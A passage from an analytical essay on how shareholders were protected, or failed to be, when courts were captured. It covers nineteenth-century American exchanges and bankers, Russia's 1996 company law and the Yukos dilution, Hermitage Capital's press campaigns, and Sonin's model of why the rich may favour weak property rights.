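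The New York Stock Exchange later became stricter about which companies it listed, largely because its members had their own money at stake. Membership was fixed at 1,100 from 1879 to 1914, so newcomers had to buy seats from existing members, and a scandal could reduce the value of a seat. Members also traded heavily with one another and stood to lose if one of them went bankrupt. The exchange therefore rejected many risky companies. London's exchange, which admitted new members cheaply, listed 3,631 issuers in 1900, compared with New York's 1,157. Coffee suggests that London could be less strict partly because British judges were less corrupt, which fits his view that exchange rules were a substitute for courts.

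Investment bankers were the other substitute. Europeans supplied an estimated 40% of the capital for American railroads, mostly by buying securities from a few banking houses that wanted to sell them more. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan began taking seats on the boards of the companies they financed. In 1869, when Gould and Fisk tried to take over the Albany & Susquehanna Railroad, the two sides again obtained rival injunctions, and their hired gangs fought to a draw. Morgan ended the fight by arranging a merger with a larger railroad, which put the company out of Gould's reach. In the late 1880s another bank placed three partners on the board of the Santa Fe Railroad and set up a voting trust, which pools shareholders' votes under trustees, to keep Gould out.

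Coffee thinks bankers protected investors mainly against outsiders who might quietly buy control and then loot the company. This would have helped more against a newcomer, like Gould in 1869, than against Gould in late 1868, when he already ran the Erie and could choose its directors.

In *Did J. P. Morgan's Men Add Value?* (1991), the economist Bradford De Long compared companies with and without a Morgan partner on the board in the years before the First World War. Coffee cites his estimate that a Morgan partner added about 30% to the value of a company's common stock.

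That is a large effect, but it is hard to say how much of it came from protecting shareholders. Morgan chose his clients and may have picked companies that would have done well anyway. His partners may have picked better managers. They also sat on the boards of competing firms, where they could discourage price-cutting. If they did, customers paid for some of the shareholders' gain. The comparison dates from about forty years after Barnard's removal, so it can't show what a Morgan partner was worth to shareholders when one side controlled the judge.

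The bankers did not fill the gap everywhere, either. Kuhn, Loeb, one of the leading houses, would not sell the common stock of industrial companies until the very end of the century, so until then it protected investors who relied on it only by not offering them those shares.

### Why the substitutes had power

One reply to Coffee is that bankers and exchanges could restrain controllers only because they had power of their own. Railroads were expensive and repeatedly needed new capital. Foreign investment in the United States rose from about $1.4 billion in 1870 to $3.3 billion in 1900. Until the First World War, six firms handled almost every share or bond issue above $10 million, so a railroad that needed such a sum could not risk offending many of them. On this view, shareholders still needed an enforcer, and the bankers filled that role because controllers had not captured them.

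The reply seems mostly right, but the Erie case shows that a controller's need for capital does not protect shareholders by itself. Gould needed money badly in 1868, and newspapers had been reporting his methods for months, yet British investors bought 100,000 shares. They were too scattered to agree to refuse him. A handful of bankers could have agreed to, which is probably why boards later listened to bankers.

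That concentration was also open to abuse. In the early 1910s a congressional inquiry, the Pujo Committee, argued that a "money trust" of New York financiers monopolised access to capital, as Frydman, Hilt and Mostrom recount in *Ownership and Control of American Public Corporations, 1880-1920*. Bankers strong enough to discipline a controller could also charge for doing so or favour their own interests, and small shareholders had little say in how the bankers used that power.

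The substitutes also worked alongside courts that were only partly captured. Gould never controlled every judge, and his opponent Vanderbilt was about as powerful as he was. Mergers, board seats and voting trusts are legal arrangements, so they protect nobody if a controller can have them all cancelled. The American record is therefore good evidence that investors can cope with bad courts, but much weaker evidence about a controller who has captured all the courts and no longer needs anyone's capital.

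Voters were the other check on controllers. Barnard had become a judge with politicians' backing, and politicians removed him after Tweed fell. Glaeser and Shleifer see the reforms of the Progressive Era, roughly the three decades before 1917, as a wider response to big business's subversion of the courts. Adams's Massachusetts Railroad Commission was an early step. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the railroads in 1887, restricted monopolies in 1890, and gave the commission power to set railroad rates in 1906. Reformers also won the direct election of senators and, in some states, the power for voters to dismiss judges.

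These reforms suggest that controllers who could buy a legislature for one session could not keep control of the whole political system. But the voters who supported the reforms mostly wanted cheaper freight, safer food and compensation for injured workers. Shareholders were a small group in 1868, and Coffee argues that laws protecting shareholders tended to come only after there were enough of them to demand such laws. Congress did not pass a general law requiring companies to tell the truth when selling securities until 1933, 65 years after Fisk took the Erie's share certificates.

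## Russia in the 1990s: a company law written for weak courts

The rules that should have protected the Erie's shareholders often depended on questions only a judge could settle, such as whether the company had spent its bond money on the railroad. In the mid-1990s, the lawyers drafting a company law for Russia tried to write rules that would hardly need a judge. Russia had privatised thousands of large firms within about two years, and its judges had almost no experience with disputes among shareholders.

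Law professors Kraakman and Black helped to develop a model statute for Russia, which became the basis of the company law that took effect in January 1996. Anna Tarassova also took part in the drafting. *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (Kraakman and Black, 1996) explains the design, and *Guide to the Russian Law on Joint Stock Companies* (Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, 1998) goes through the law section by section. Two years after the guide, the three published a long account of what had gone wrong in Russia, in which they acknowledge that they were judging their own work.

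### Rules that work through votes

A self-enforcing rule works through votes and procedures inside the firm and needs little help from a court. Kraakman and Black thought emerging economies should not simply copy the statutes of rich countries, because those statutes assume that courts, regulators, markets and business custom will restrain a controller. American judges can apply a vague duty of fairness because they have a century of earlier cases to guide them, but Russian judges in 1996 had none, and a vague duty gave dishonest judges wide discretion. Their model therefore relied on rules with clear thresholds, and on large outside shareholders who could use them.

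The best-known device is cumulative voting. Under ordinary voting, a controller with 51 of a firm's 100 shares fills every seat on the board. Under cumulative voting, each share carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder can give all of them to one candidate. If the board has nine seats, an outsider with 15 shares can give her candidate 135 votes. To keep him out, the other shareholders would have to give nine candidates more than 135 votes each, which would take over 1,215 votes, and they have only 765. With *n* seats, any stake above 1/(*n* + 1) guarantees a seat, which for a board of nine means just over 10%.

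The Russian law required cumulative voting in companies with more than 1,000 shareholders, which let a large enough minority elect a director. One director in nine cannot block anything, but he can ask for the accounts and warn other shareholders about a suspicious contract. Shareholders elected the whole board each year and could dismiss directors chosen this way only all at once, so a controller could not remove just the one who opposed him. Cumulative voting would have been less effective with a board like Gould's in 1869, where only some seats came up for election each year. If three of nine seats come up at a time, an outsider needs more than 25% of the votes to be sure of winning one.

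The model required deals between a firm and its controller to be approved by a majority of the directors with no interest in the deal and by a majority of the shareholders with none. The Russian law required the shareholder vote only for larger deals. If a controller with 30 of 100 shares wants the firm to buy supplies from his other company at a price inflated by 100, he cannot vote his own shares. If everyone else votes, holders of 36 of the other 70 shares must agree to lose money. No judge has to decide what a fair price would have been. Honest deals can still go ahead, which matters where the controller's other company may be the only one that makes a part.

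Pre-emptive rights address dilution by giving existing shareholders the first chance to buy new shares in proportion to their holdings. If the controller has the firm issue 100 new shares for almost nothing, the other owners, who hold 70% of the firm, can buy 70 of them at the same price. The low price then does no harm because everyone's percentage stays the same. Again, no court has to value the firm, but the outsiders need to hear about the issue in time and have the cash to take part.

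Buy-out rights let shareholders sell their shares and leave if they expect trouble but lack the votes to prevent it. A shareholder who voted against a merger or the sale of a large part of the company's assets could make the company buy her shares at market value. Anyone who acquired 30% of a large company also had to offer to buy out the remaining shareholders, unless those shareholders or the company's charter had waived this requirement.

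Kraakman and Black also wanted the law to set severe penalties, to make up for the low chance that anyone would impose them. But Glaeser and Shleifer argue that a larger fine gives a controller more reason to subvert the court.

### What the rules still needed from a court

All of these devices depend on a list of who owns the shares. In 1994, the managers of an aluminium smelter in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, erased a British trading group's sizeable minority stake from their register. The 1996 law therefore required companies with more than 500 shareholders to hand their registers to a separate firm. That helps only if the controller doesn't own or intimidate the registrar. If he does, a shareholder missing from the list has to go to court to prove her ownership.

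Double approval requires someone to decide which shareholders have no interest in the deal. A controller can hide extra shares in companies that appear to belong to strangers. If he secretly owns 36 of the 70 "independent" shares, he can approve the inflated contract alone. But he then owns 66 shares in total, so the contract takes value from only 34 shares held by other people, instead of 70. He does better if he can direct votes without paying for the shares. Many Russian workers owned shares in the firms that employed them, and managers could influence their votes by threatening to dismiss them.

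Buy-out rights depend most on outside help, because a court or an appraiser has to value the shares and then someone has to make the company pay. A mine that can get its pollution damages reduced to zero can get a share price reduced in the same way. The Russian law also capped the amount a company had to spend on these purchases at 10% of its net assets, so in a serious dispute the money could run out before all the dissenters had been bought out.

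Kraakman and Black aimed to minimize the use of courts, not to eliminate it. Their model probably suits a country where judges are slow, ignorant or timid, because shareholders can settle most disputes by voting. It protects them much less where a controller can obtain any court order he likes, because a judge can determine the result of a vote by deciding who may take part.

### Raising a firm's value or taking it

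Between 1992 and 1994, the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, while managers and workers could buy large stakes in their own firms cheaply. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Kraakman, Black and Tarassova write that they had supported rapid mass privatisation and expected the profit motive to revive the economy. They judge the voucher auctions moderately honest but say they left managers in control. The government then sold some of the largest companies at very low prices to a few well-connected men.

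The reformers expected a private owner to look after his property. But as Kraakman and colleagues put it, he had two ways to make money from a firm. He could raise its value, which was difficult and uncertain, or he could take its existing value and send it abroad, where no later Russian government could reach it.

A simple calculation shows when each choice pays. Suppose a controller owns a share *s* of a firm that would be worth *W* if he ran it well, and he expects to keep his stake with probability *q*. He can instead take *T* for himself, leaving a firm worth *R*. Looting then pays if

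*T* + *s* × *q* × *R* > *s* × *q* × *W*

In the table, *T* is 60 and *R* is 40.

| Controller's stake | Chance of keeping it | Value if he runs the firm well | His payoff from running it well | His payoff from looting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| 30% | 100% | 200 | 60 | 72 |
| 50% | 50% | 200 | 50 | 70 |
| 50% | 100% | 120 | 60 | 80 |

In the top row the owner runs the firm well, as the reformers hoped. With a smaller stake he loots, because more of the damage falls on other people. He also loots if he thinks there is an even chance that officials or rivals will take the firm from him, since they can't reach money he has moved abroad. In the bottom row his stake is large and secure, but the firm cannot raise money for good projects on reasonable terms, so running it well is worth less. Heavy taxes, extortion and his own inexperience have the same effect. When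 he loots a firm that could have been worth 200, the total value falls to 100.

Several of these conditions reinforced one another in Russia. Investors expected controllers to cheat, so outside finance was expensive, which gave controllers less reason to be honest. Controllers were most at risk of losing a firm if they had acquired it in a way that a later government might question.

Modest law enforcement could have made honesty the better choice in every row of the table, since an expected penalty of slightly more than 20 would be enough. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and a controller who could take 150 would need a much stronger deterrent. Still, the example suggests why the same owner might behave quite differently under somewhat better courts.

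Honest owners did not buy firms from looters, even though a well-run firm is worth more. Kraakman and colleagues give several reasons. Few honest buyers had enough capital, and those who did could not trust the firms' accounts. A dishonest owner may also value control more highly. If a firm is worth 100 under either owner, a half stake is worth 50 to someone who shares the profits and up to 100 to someone who takes everything. Honest buyers can outbid looters only when they can add enough value to make up the difference.

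### Oil at $8.60 a barrel

Yukos was a holding company that owned oil producers in Siberia and on the Volga. In 1995 Bank Menatep, controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, acquired it through a scheme in which the government borrowed from banks and offered shares in its best companies as security. The government did not repay the loans, and the banks that had organised the auctions ended up with the shares. Menatep's side obtained 78% of Yukos for a little over $300 million. Within two years the stock market valued the company at several billion dollars.

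Yukos reported revenue of $8.60 per barrel of oil for 1996. Kraakman and colleagues estimate that this was about $4 too low, and they allege that Khodorkovsky skimmed the difference, more than 30 cents of every dollar of revenue. Yukos produced roughly 250 million barrels that year, so $4 a barrel would come to about $1 billion, or three times what Menatep's side had paid for control. Kraakman and colleagues also accuse Khodorkovsky of leaving workers unpaid, defaulting on taxes, failing to reinvest in the oil fields and destroying the value of minority shares in both Yukos and its producers.

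The reported $8.60 comes from the accounts, but the missing $4 is an estimate that depends on how much oil Yukos could export and what Russian customers paid. In 1996 many customers paid late, in goods, or not at all, so an honest Russian oil company would also have earned less than the world price. Even if the estimate is off by a dollar, hundreds of millions of dollars would still be unexplained.

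The group's structure gave its controller a strong reason to move profits. If a bank owns 80% of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of an oil producer, the bank has a claim to only 40 cents of each dollar the producer distributes. If the producer sells its oil cheaply to the holding company, the bank's claim on the diverted profit rises to 80 cents per dollar. If the holding company then sells the oil cheaply to a trading firm that the bank's owners secretly control, they can capture the whole dollar. At each step, a different group of minority shareholders loses, and the tax office may also lose.

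Kraakman and colleagues doubt that Khodorkovsky could have earned even a fraction as much by running Yukos honestly. That was a reasonable view of the years they studied, but it depends on how long he expected to keep the company. After 1999 he began running it more honestly and its share price rose enormously, which suggests that honest management was worth more than they thought, at least to an owner who could keep his shares.

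### New shares for unknown buyers

In August 1998 the Russian government defaulted on its debts, the rouble collapsed and Menatep failed. Oil was very cheap that year. Foreign banks had lent Menatep money against a large block of Yukos shares, and now had a claim to them. In terms of the table, Khodorkovsky's chance of keeping his stake and the value of running the company well had both fallen sharply.

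Yukos held just over half the votes in each of its three main producers, Yuganskneftegaz, Samaraneftegaz and Tomskneft. The American investor Kenneth Dart was among the largest outside shareholders, with more than 10%. In early 1999 Yukos asked the producers' shareholders to approve large issues of new shares to little-known offshore companies. According to Kraakman and colleagues, it also asked them to approve selling oil for years to come at about $1.30 a barrel, roughly a tenth of the world price.

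The offshore companies were important because their owners were hard to identify. If the new shares tripled the total, an outsider with 12% would be left with 4%. Yukos's own stake would shrink too, shifting value to the buyers and leaving less for Yukos's minority shareholders and the foreign banks. Kraakman and colleagues concluded that the buyers were acting for Khodorkovsky. The inference is strong, because a controller would be unlikely to give his best assets to strangers, but it is based on who gained rather than on a record of ownership.

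As written, the company law should have stopped these transactions. The share issues needed three-quarters of the votes cast, and Yukos had little more than half. The oil contracts were deals between each producer and its controller, so they needed the approval of shareholders with no stake in the deals. Dart and the other outside shareholders had enough votes to defeat the proposals and strong reason to do so.

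According to Kraakman and colleagues, Yukos obtained a court order the day before the meetings declaring that the minority shareholders had been acting together in breach of the competition law. The judge barred all shareholders from voting except Yukos and those connected with it. When the outsiders arrived, armed guards used the order to turn most of them away. The remaining shareholders then passed the proposals.

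Suppose a resolution needs three-quarters of the votes at a meeting, holders of 90 out of 100 shares attend, and Yukos has 51 of those shares. Yukos has about 57% of the votes and loses. If the judge bars the other 39 shares from voting, Yukos has 100% and wins. The three-quarters rule remained in force, and the meetings complied with it.

The order was especially damaging to a self-enforcing law, which relies on outside shareholders combining their votes to protect themselves, because the court treated their combining as an offence. It came a day before the vote, so they had no time to appeal. Kraakman and colleagues call the judge compliant, which fits the timing and breadth of his order. They do not show how Yukos secured his help, and as with Judge Barnard, a judge can serve one side without taking a bribe.

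A shareholder who challenged such an order afterwards was unlikely to win. Kraakman and colleagues report that someone suing a large company usually lost at trial and on the first appeal, because of corruption, local loyalty or both. Russian courts wanted documents as proof, and the controller had them. A strong case had a fair chance before the higher courts, but reaching them took years, and a shareholder who won there had to return to the original court to have the judgment enforced.

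Dart was rich enough to keep fighting in the press and in foreign courts, and in December 1999 Yukos bought his shares in a settlement whose terms neither side disclosed. The Erie war had ended much the same way for Vanderbilt. In both cases, the outsider who could seriously harm the controller got a private settlement, while shareholders too small to finance a campaign had no comparable leverage.

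### The Securities Commission

Russia did have a regulator for these disputes, the Federal Securities Commission. It registered new share issues, so it could in principle stop a dilution before it took effect. In early 1998 it had cancelled an issue at another oil company, Sidanko, after the investment fund Hermitage Capital campaigned against it in the press. The commission's chairman, Dmitri Vasiliev, had worked on privatisation and was a determined defender of outside shareholders.

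The Commission also investigated Yukos, but made much less progress. The producers' shareholders had formally approved the new share issues, and a court had ruled on who could vote. To show that the approval was a sham, the Commission had to challenge a judge's order or prove who owned companies in places where it had no powers. The fines it could impose on its own were trivial for an oil company. It needed prosecutors and courts to impose heavier penalties, and they did not help. Vasiliev resigned in October 1999, complaining that the government had not supported him.

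Glaeser and Shleifer's case for regulators assumes a powerful agency, so Vasiliev's defeat does not refute it. His agency had a small staff and few allies in government, and it faced men who had financed the president's 1996 re-election campaign.

The Commission succeeded in the Sidanko case, but Sidanko's controllers had not obtained a court order and had foreign partners to keep happy, so the case does not show that the Commission could win whenever it tried. Its success seems to have depended on whether the controller thought he had something to lose from a scandal.

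### Owners who did not want enforcement

The reformers' political argument for moving fast was that private owners would want secure property and would press the state for honest courts. Kraakman and colleagues report that the new owners instead used their wealth to corrupt the government further and to block reforms that might have restrained them.

This fits the dilemma in the table. Better courts would hurt a controller who plans to loot a firm, and also one who fears questions about how he acquired it. Either one has more money to spend on preventing reform than the minority shareholders have to promote it. The model by Glaeser and colleagues covered only one round of theft. Kraakman and colleagues describe the later rounds, in which controllers used the proceeds of privatisation to buy judges and officials, who then had their own reasons to resist change.

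Their evidence is mostly what they saw as advisers, together with press reports and individual cases such as Yukos. It shows convincingly how some of the richest owners behaved, but it can't show how typical they were. It also covers a short period. The company law was less than four years old when Vasiliev resigned, and owners may come to see courts differently once they have taken what they want.

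The three also had something at stake, since the drafters deserve more of the blame if the law's rules were easy to evade than if they wrote a reasonable statute for a country that lacked honest enforcers. The Yukos meetings support the lack of enforcers as the explanation fairly well, because it is hard to think of wording that would have survived that court order. Weak rules explain more of the ordinary self-dealing, in which managers hid their interest in a contract and no vote took place. The drafters could perhaps have made that harder by requiring fuller disclosure, but someone would have had to check what the managers disclosed.

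Fox and Heller put more weight on the initial structure of privatisation, to which they trace Russia's poor corporate governance. In their view, a better division of ownership might have prevented some of the harm. Kraakman and colleagues reply, in effect, that the details of the plan mattered less than the lack of controls on self-dealing. Their best evidence is the Czech Republic, where outsiders could gain control of firms through the stock market, but many of them looted the firms because nothing restrained them.

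### The reformers' defence

Anatoly Chubais, who ran the privatisation programme, and many foreign advisers did not deny the corruption, but they argued that any private owner was better than the state, because even someone who had acquired a company dishonestly would profit from improving it. They also feared that delay would let the Communists return to power and reverse the reforms.

Their strongest point is that managers were already stealing from state firms before privatisation, and a slower programme would have left them in charge. Kraakman and colleagues concede much of this. They note that Ukraine had not privatised its large firms, yet was as corrupt as Russia and had done even worse economically. They do not blame privatisation for Russia's economic problems, and they accept that if a government is bad enough, people will steal the assets whoever owns them.

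Their remaining criticism concerns the order of reforms. They think that controls on self-dealing should come before the sale of large firms, or at least alongside it, because otherwise the theft is over before anyone can learn to stop it. They acknowledge that this is difficult, since regulators and prosecutors learn by pursuing real cases and a country therefore cannot complete its enforcement system before selling the firms, so they recommend privatising in stages.

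Poland opened its securities commission and stock exchange in 1991, when only a handful of companies had shares to trade, and did not start mass privatisation until 1995. The programme covered only about 500 firms, while new private businesses supplied much of the country's growth. Polish shareholders also had disputes with controllers, but few resembled those in the Russian oil industry. Glaeser and Shleifer credit the Polish commission for the stock market's success, and the order of events supports their view.

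But there was also far more to steal in Russia. A manager who took over a Polish furniture factory might have been able to steal a few million dollars, while whoever controlled a Siberian oil producer could take hundreds of millions a year in oil that he could sell for dollars. Equally good enforcers would have deterred fewer thefts in Russia, because a penalty that outweighs the gain from stealing from a factory may be small compared with the gain from stealing from an oil producer.

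People also have more reason to bribe a court when more money is at stake, as in the model of bribed judges. Polish judges may have been more honest than Russian ones, or fewer people may have tried to bribe them. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these explanations, and Poland's commission never faced an opponent with an oil company's money.

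## Hermitage Capital: press exposure when courts and regulators do not act

Russia's Securities Commission stopped the dilution at Sidanko after foreign newspapers wrote about it, but one case cannot show that the coverage caused the commission to act. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied many disputes between Russian companies and their shareholders from 1999 to 2002 and found that coverage in the British and American press made a company more likely to reverse the disputed action.

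Hermitage's lobbying produced some of that coverage. William Browder founded the fund in 1996 and was managing about $800 million by 2002. *The Hermitage Fund* (Dyck, 2002), a Harvard Business School teaching case that relies heavily on Browder's own account, describes how he worked. His staff traced where a company's assets had gone, simplified the story, and gave a piece of it to one journalist, warning that a competitor would get it in three days.

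Browder also sued. By his count Hermitage had taken part in 32 lawsuits and lost 31, but he thought them worthwhile because newspapers wrote about fifty times as many words when he filed a case as when a court dismissed it.

### Who had to read the story

In December 1997 Sidanko's controllers proposed a bond issue that would raise the number of shares from 232 million to 635 million. Only they could take part, at about 96% below the market price. Hermitage's 2% of the company would have shrunk to about 0.7%.

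The leading controller was the banker Vladimir Potanin, who also controlled *Izvestia* and several other Russian publications. Other tycoons owned much of the rest of the national press, so Russian readers had reason to distrust its coverage of any of them. Potanin had less influence over the *Financial Times*, and he cared what some of its readers thought, including BP, which had just agreed to buy 10% of Sidanko, and the financier George Soros, his partner in another investment. Browder contacted BP, his backer Edmond Safra called Soros, and in February 1998 the *Financial Times* reported on its front page that BP was under "moral pressure" to intervene.

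The coverage also helped the regulator. Browder recalls that Vasiliev, the commission's chairman, asked him several times to raise particular points in the press, because Vasiliev thought it too dangerous to appear to start a fight with Potanin. Once a scandal was public, Vasiliev could present himself as responding to it. The commission cancelled the issue that month.

Dyck and colleagues find signs in their wider data that coverage worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act. When it worked through regulators, shareholders still depended on a domestic enforcer, though a timid one was enough. In the model of bribed judges, publicity would make a correct ruling worth more to the official, because he would look bad if he did nothing.

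Publicity had less effect when controllers wanted nothing from foreigners. According to Browder, Russia's default in August 1998 closed the capital markets to Russian companies, and most managers then decided they would gain more by stealing than by behaving well. By 2002 many of the richest owners wanted invitations to the World Economic Forum in Davos or seats on the boards of Western museums, and he found them easier to embarrass.

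### What one more article was worth

Dyck and colleagues took the violations they studied from a leading Russian investment bank's weekly bulletin on corporate governance, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They used issues from December 1998 to June 2002 and counted the newspaper articles about each violation. Zingales (2008), summarizing the study, reports that one more article in the *Financial Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* raised the chance of a reversal by five percentage points.

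The average violation threatened to take 57% of the value of the shares. Five percent of 57% is a little under 3%, so an extra article was worth about that much of a shareholder's stake, or $570,000 for a fund with $20 million in the company. Browder put the out-of-pocket cost of a campaign's lawsuits at $10,000 to $30,000, so one extra article could repay it many times over. Someone with $5,000 of shares would gain only about $140, so they would never start a campaign, but they would benefit from Hermitage's.

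Still, an extra article changes the result only about one time in twenty. A reversal only takes back what the controller gained, so it deters him only if the damage to his reputation also hurts him.

The effect of press coverage is hard to measure because newspapers prefer to cover the worst abuses, which may also be the most likely to provoke a reaction. A simple comparison could then credit the press with reversals that would have happened anyway. Dyck and colleagues addressed this by using the shares that Hermitage already held at the start of the period. If two companies later commit equally serious violations and Hermitage owned shares in only one of them, its lobbying will bring that company more coverage for a reason unrelated to the violation's severity. If companies in which Hermitage held shares also reverse more violations, coverage is a likely cause. Dyck and colleagues still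 found an effect of coverage when they used this method.

The method also partly addresses the concern that Hermitage chose fights it could win, because it uses the fund's early holdings rather than its later choice of campaigns. But the early holdings were not random. Before the 1998 crisis, Browder preferred companies whose controllers owned most of the shares, and he avoided subsidiaries from which controllers were stripping assets. Hermitage may therefore have started with companies whose controllers had less to gain from cheating and yielded to pressure more easily.

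A second difficulty is that Hermitage not only talked to journalists about its companies but also organised shareholders, lobbied ministers and hired lawyers. If any of this worked without publicity, anyone using this method would wrongly attribute the result to the press.

It is plausible that coverage helped, and this fits what participants described, but the five-point figure is much less certain and applies only to violations that the bank's analysts had noticed. Zingales adds that coverage worked only against conduct that broke widely accepted norms, which would exclude many less obvious ways of favouring a controller.

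Hermitage's own campaigns give a rough idea of how often publicity failed. Dyck lists eight up to 2002.

| Company | Year | Complaint | Result by mid-2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidanko | 1998 | Dilution | Regulator cancelled the share issue |
| Avisma | 1998 | Asset stripping | Cash settlement after an injunction abroad |
| Surgutneftegaz | 1999 | Unfair share swap | None |
| Yukos | 1999 | Abuse of minority shareholders | None listed |
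| UES | 2000 | Asset stripping | New restructuring plan and charter |
| Sberbank | 2001 | Dilution | Twelve lawsuits lost, but a new law on share issues followed |
| Volzhanka | 2001 | Asset stripping | Still in court |
| Gazprom | 2001 | Asset stripping | Government replaced the chief executive |

Hermitage's summary of its results leaves out Yukos, where shareholders' meetings at the producers had approved the dilution. Only Sidanko and UES, the national electricity company, clearly changed the plans Hermitage had attacked. Avisma settled after Hermitage got money seized offshore, so a foreign court probably mattered more there than the newspapers. At Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, the benefit went to shareholders in general. A law that took effect in January 2002 made pre-emptive rights compulsory. Browder claimed some credit for it, but his former ally Boris Fyodorov said that nobody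 in the government had heard of him.

### Gazprom's missing gas

The gas producer Gazprom was Russia's largest company and supplied about a quarter of the government's revenue. Investors valued its reserves at a tiny fraction of what they paid for Western oil companies' reserves, partly because they thought managers had stolen most of Gazprom's.

Hermitage matched two sets of records to work out how much of Gazprom's reserves had left the company. The Securities Commission's detailed company filings, which a World Bank loan had helped to put in order, showed which firms had received Gazprom's assets. A copy of Moscow's company register, which Browder's head of research bought from a street hawker, showed who owned those firms. Hermitage found that 9.6% of the reserves had left. Much of the gas had gone at very low prices to Itera, a firm that current and former Gazprom executives reportedly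 owned in part. Gazprom was also paying inflated prices to a pipeline builder that reportedly belonged to executives' children.

Browder raised Gazprom to 20% of the fund, the most the fund's rules allowed, and began to release the findings. He profited because the theft was smaller than investors feared, so he had a motive to publicise both the theft and its limits.

Between October 2000 and March 2001, the main British and American business papers ran the story. Holders of 10% of the shares could demand an independent audit, and in December Hermitage and a broker gathered the votes of 10.11%. Gazprom's board refused the audit, although Browder says it had no legal right to do so. He did not appeal, because the shareholders who had lent him their votes would all have had to join the lawsuit.

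Press coverage achieved more than the legal right had. According to Browder, the economy minister, who sat on the board, waved a *Business Week* article about the transfers at a board meeting and said something had to be done. The board then agreed to an audit, but gave it to PricewaterhouseCoopers, the firm that had been approving Gazprom's accounts all along. PricewaterhouseCoopers found no wrongdoing. Hermitage sued the firm in April 2002 and lost, and in June Browder failed to win a seat on the board.

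In May 2001, the government dismissed Gazprom's chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev. Investors expected the asset stripping to stop, although his dismissal did not by itself return any gas. Gazprom's shares rose 88% in the first half of 2002, while a broad index of Russian shares rose about 20%.

Hermitage probably supplied evidence and an occasion to a government that already had the power and a reason to remove Vyakhirev, rather than defeating a controller through the press. The government was Gazprom's largest shareholder, so it could remove the company's managers, and the transfers had harmed it too. Vladimir Putin, who had become president in 2000, was reasserting the state's authority over powerful businessmen and may have wanted Vyakhirev out anyway.

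### When the state became the opponent

In November 2005 Russia refused to let Browder back into the country, citing national security. IR Impact's *Out in the cold and talking Russian Corporate governance* (2006) reports that he earned $130 million in 2005 and was running the fund from abroad. But his main advantage had been being in Moscow, where he could find documents that other investors never saw.

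Officials never explained the decision in detail. One plausible reason is that the state had by then taken majority control of Gazprom and tightened its hold on other large companies, so a story about theft in such a company now embarrassed the officials who would have had to respond.

The tax fraud that followed used three of Hermitage's Russian subsidiaries. According to Hermitage, police raided its Moscow office in 2007 and took the subsidiaries' corporate documents and seals, which other people then used to register themselves as the owners. Accomplices sued the companies over invented debts, and the companies' new lawyers admitted the claims. The resulting court judgments wiped out the companies' past profits on paper, so the new owners could reclaim the roughly $230 million in tax that Hermitage had paid on them. Hermitage had already moved its investors' money out of Russia, so the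 loss fell on the Russian treasury.

Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser working for Hermitage, accused officials of taking part. The authorities arrested him in late 2008 on charges of tax evasion. He died in a Moscow detention centre in November 2009, aged 37. A Russian court convicted him posthumously in 2013.

Many accounts of the case come from Browder or the Russian government, so the most useful record is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019). The Court found that Russia had violated Magnitsky's rights to life and a fair trial, and had convicted him without respecting the presumption of innocence. Reuters' *Russia Flouted Dead Lawyer Magnitsky's Rights* (2019) summarises the ruling as finding that he received inadequate medical care, that guards ill-treated him, and that the authorities did not properly investigate his death.

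The European Court of Human Rights agreed that the authorities had a reasonable suspicion against Magnitsky throughout the investigation, and it rejected his family's complaint that his arrest was arbitrary. Russia's Justice Ministry said this meant that his detention had fully met the European standard. VOA rated that claim misleading, since the Court also held that Russia had kept him in custody too long without sufficient reasons. The ruling establishes that the state failed to protect a man in its custody and then tried him unfairly, but it does not establish that officials planned his death or identify who took the $230 million.

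The judgment came ten years after he died. The Court awarded his widow and mother €34,000, according to the Associated Press (2019).

The case drew far more publicity than Hermitage had achieved over Gazprom. This did not persuade the Russian authorities to treat Magnitsky as a victim, but it led foreign legislatures to act. In 2012 the United States passed a law in his name that barred Russians it held responsible from entering the country and froze their American assets. Other countries later passed their own "Magnitsky Acts", according to DW's *Europe rights court rules against Russia on Magnitsky* (2019).

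These laws did not need a Russian judge or regulator, but like the Sidanko campaign, they depended on the target wanting something that outsiders could refuse. Potanin gave way when people he wanted to do business with could read about him and object. A Russian official has reason to fear a Magnitsky Act if he keeps money in London or wants to visit New York, but otherwise foreigners can only deny him things he does not want.

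## The seizure of Yukos, and whether dominant owners come to want impartial courts

Browder was an outsider in Russia, and the state could refuse to let him in. The men who controlled the largest companies had far more influence over judges and ministers, and the reformers had counted on them to press for honest courts. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang?*, quote the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who predicted that institutions "would follow private property rather than the other way around". Shleifer later helped write the model of bribed judges, which gives much less reason for hope about the rich.

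The hope that dominant owners would come to want impartial courts was reasonable, since the richer they were, the more they had to lose from theft. If it were right, captured courts would be a temporary problem, because minority shareholders would share the law's protection once the controllers were rich enough to want it. But an owner can want his own property to be safe without wanting a court that would also rule against him.

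### Owners who can buy their own protection

Sonin (2002), in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, built a model in which rich people prefer weak courts. Everyone divides their wealth between consumption, productive investment and private protection, which can mean guards, lawyers or a corrupt relationship with an official. Where the state protects property badly, private protection also helps its owner take other people's capital. Each person ends up with a share of the economy's capital proportional to

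*k* × *h*^θ

where *k* is what he invested and *h* is what he spent on protection. The exponent θ measures how much private protection matters, and it is zero when the state protects everyone fully.

Suppose one man has wealth of 20 and eighty other people have 1 each, and everyone cares equally about today and tomorrow. With full public protection, each person consumes half their wealth and invests the rest. If θ is 1, each consumes a third, invests a third and spends a third on protection. The rich man then invests 20 times as much as each of the others and spends 20 times as much on protection, so he gets 400 times as much capital.

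| | Full public protection | Weak public protection (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Total productive capital | 50 | 33.3 |
| Rich man's capital | 10 | 27.8 |
| Each other person's capital | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Rich man's consumption today | 10 | 6.7 |

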